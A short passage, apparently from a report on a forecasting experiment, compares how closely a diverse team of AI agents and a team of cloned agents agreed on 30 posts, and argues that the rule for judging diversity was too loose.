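Jozefiak's most useful precaution was to check whether the diverse agents' forecasts differed. On the first night, their written reasons sounded very different, but their probabilities were within 0.05 of one another on 26 of the 30 posts. The average correlation between two agents' forecasts was 0.909 in the diverse team and 0.959 among the clones. This met Jozefiak's rule, which required only that the diverse team's correlation be lower than the clones'. A better rule would set a maximum correlation in advance. Jozefiak concluded that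 the five agents did think differently over the whole trial, but they still did no better than the constant.
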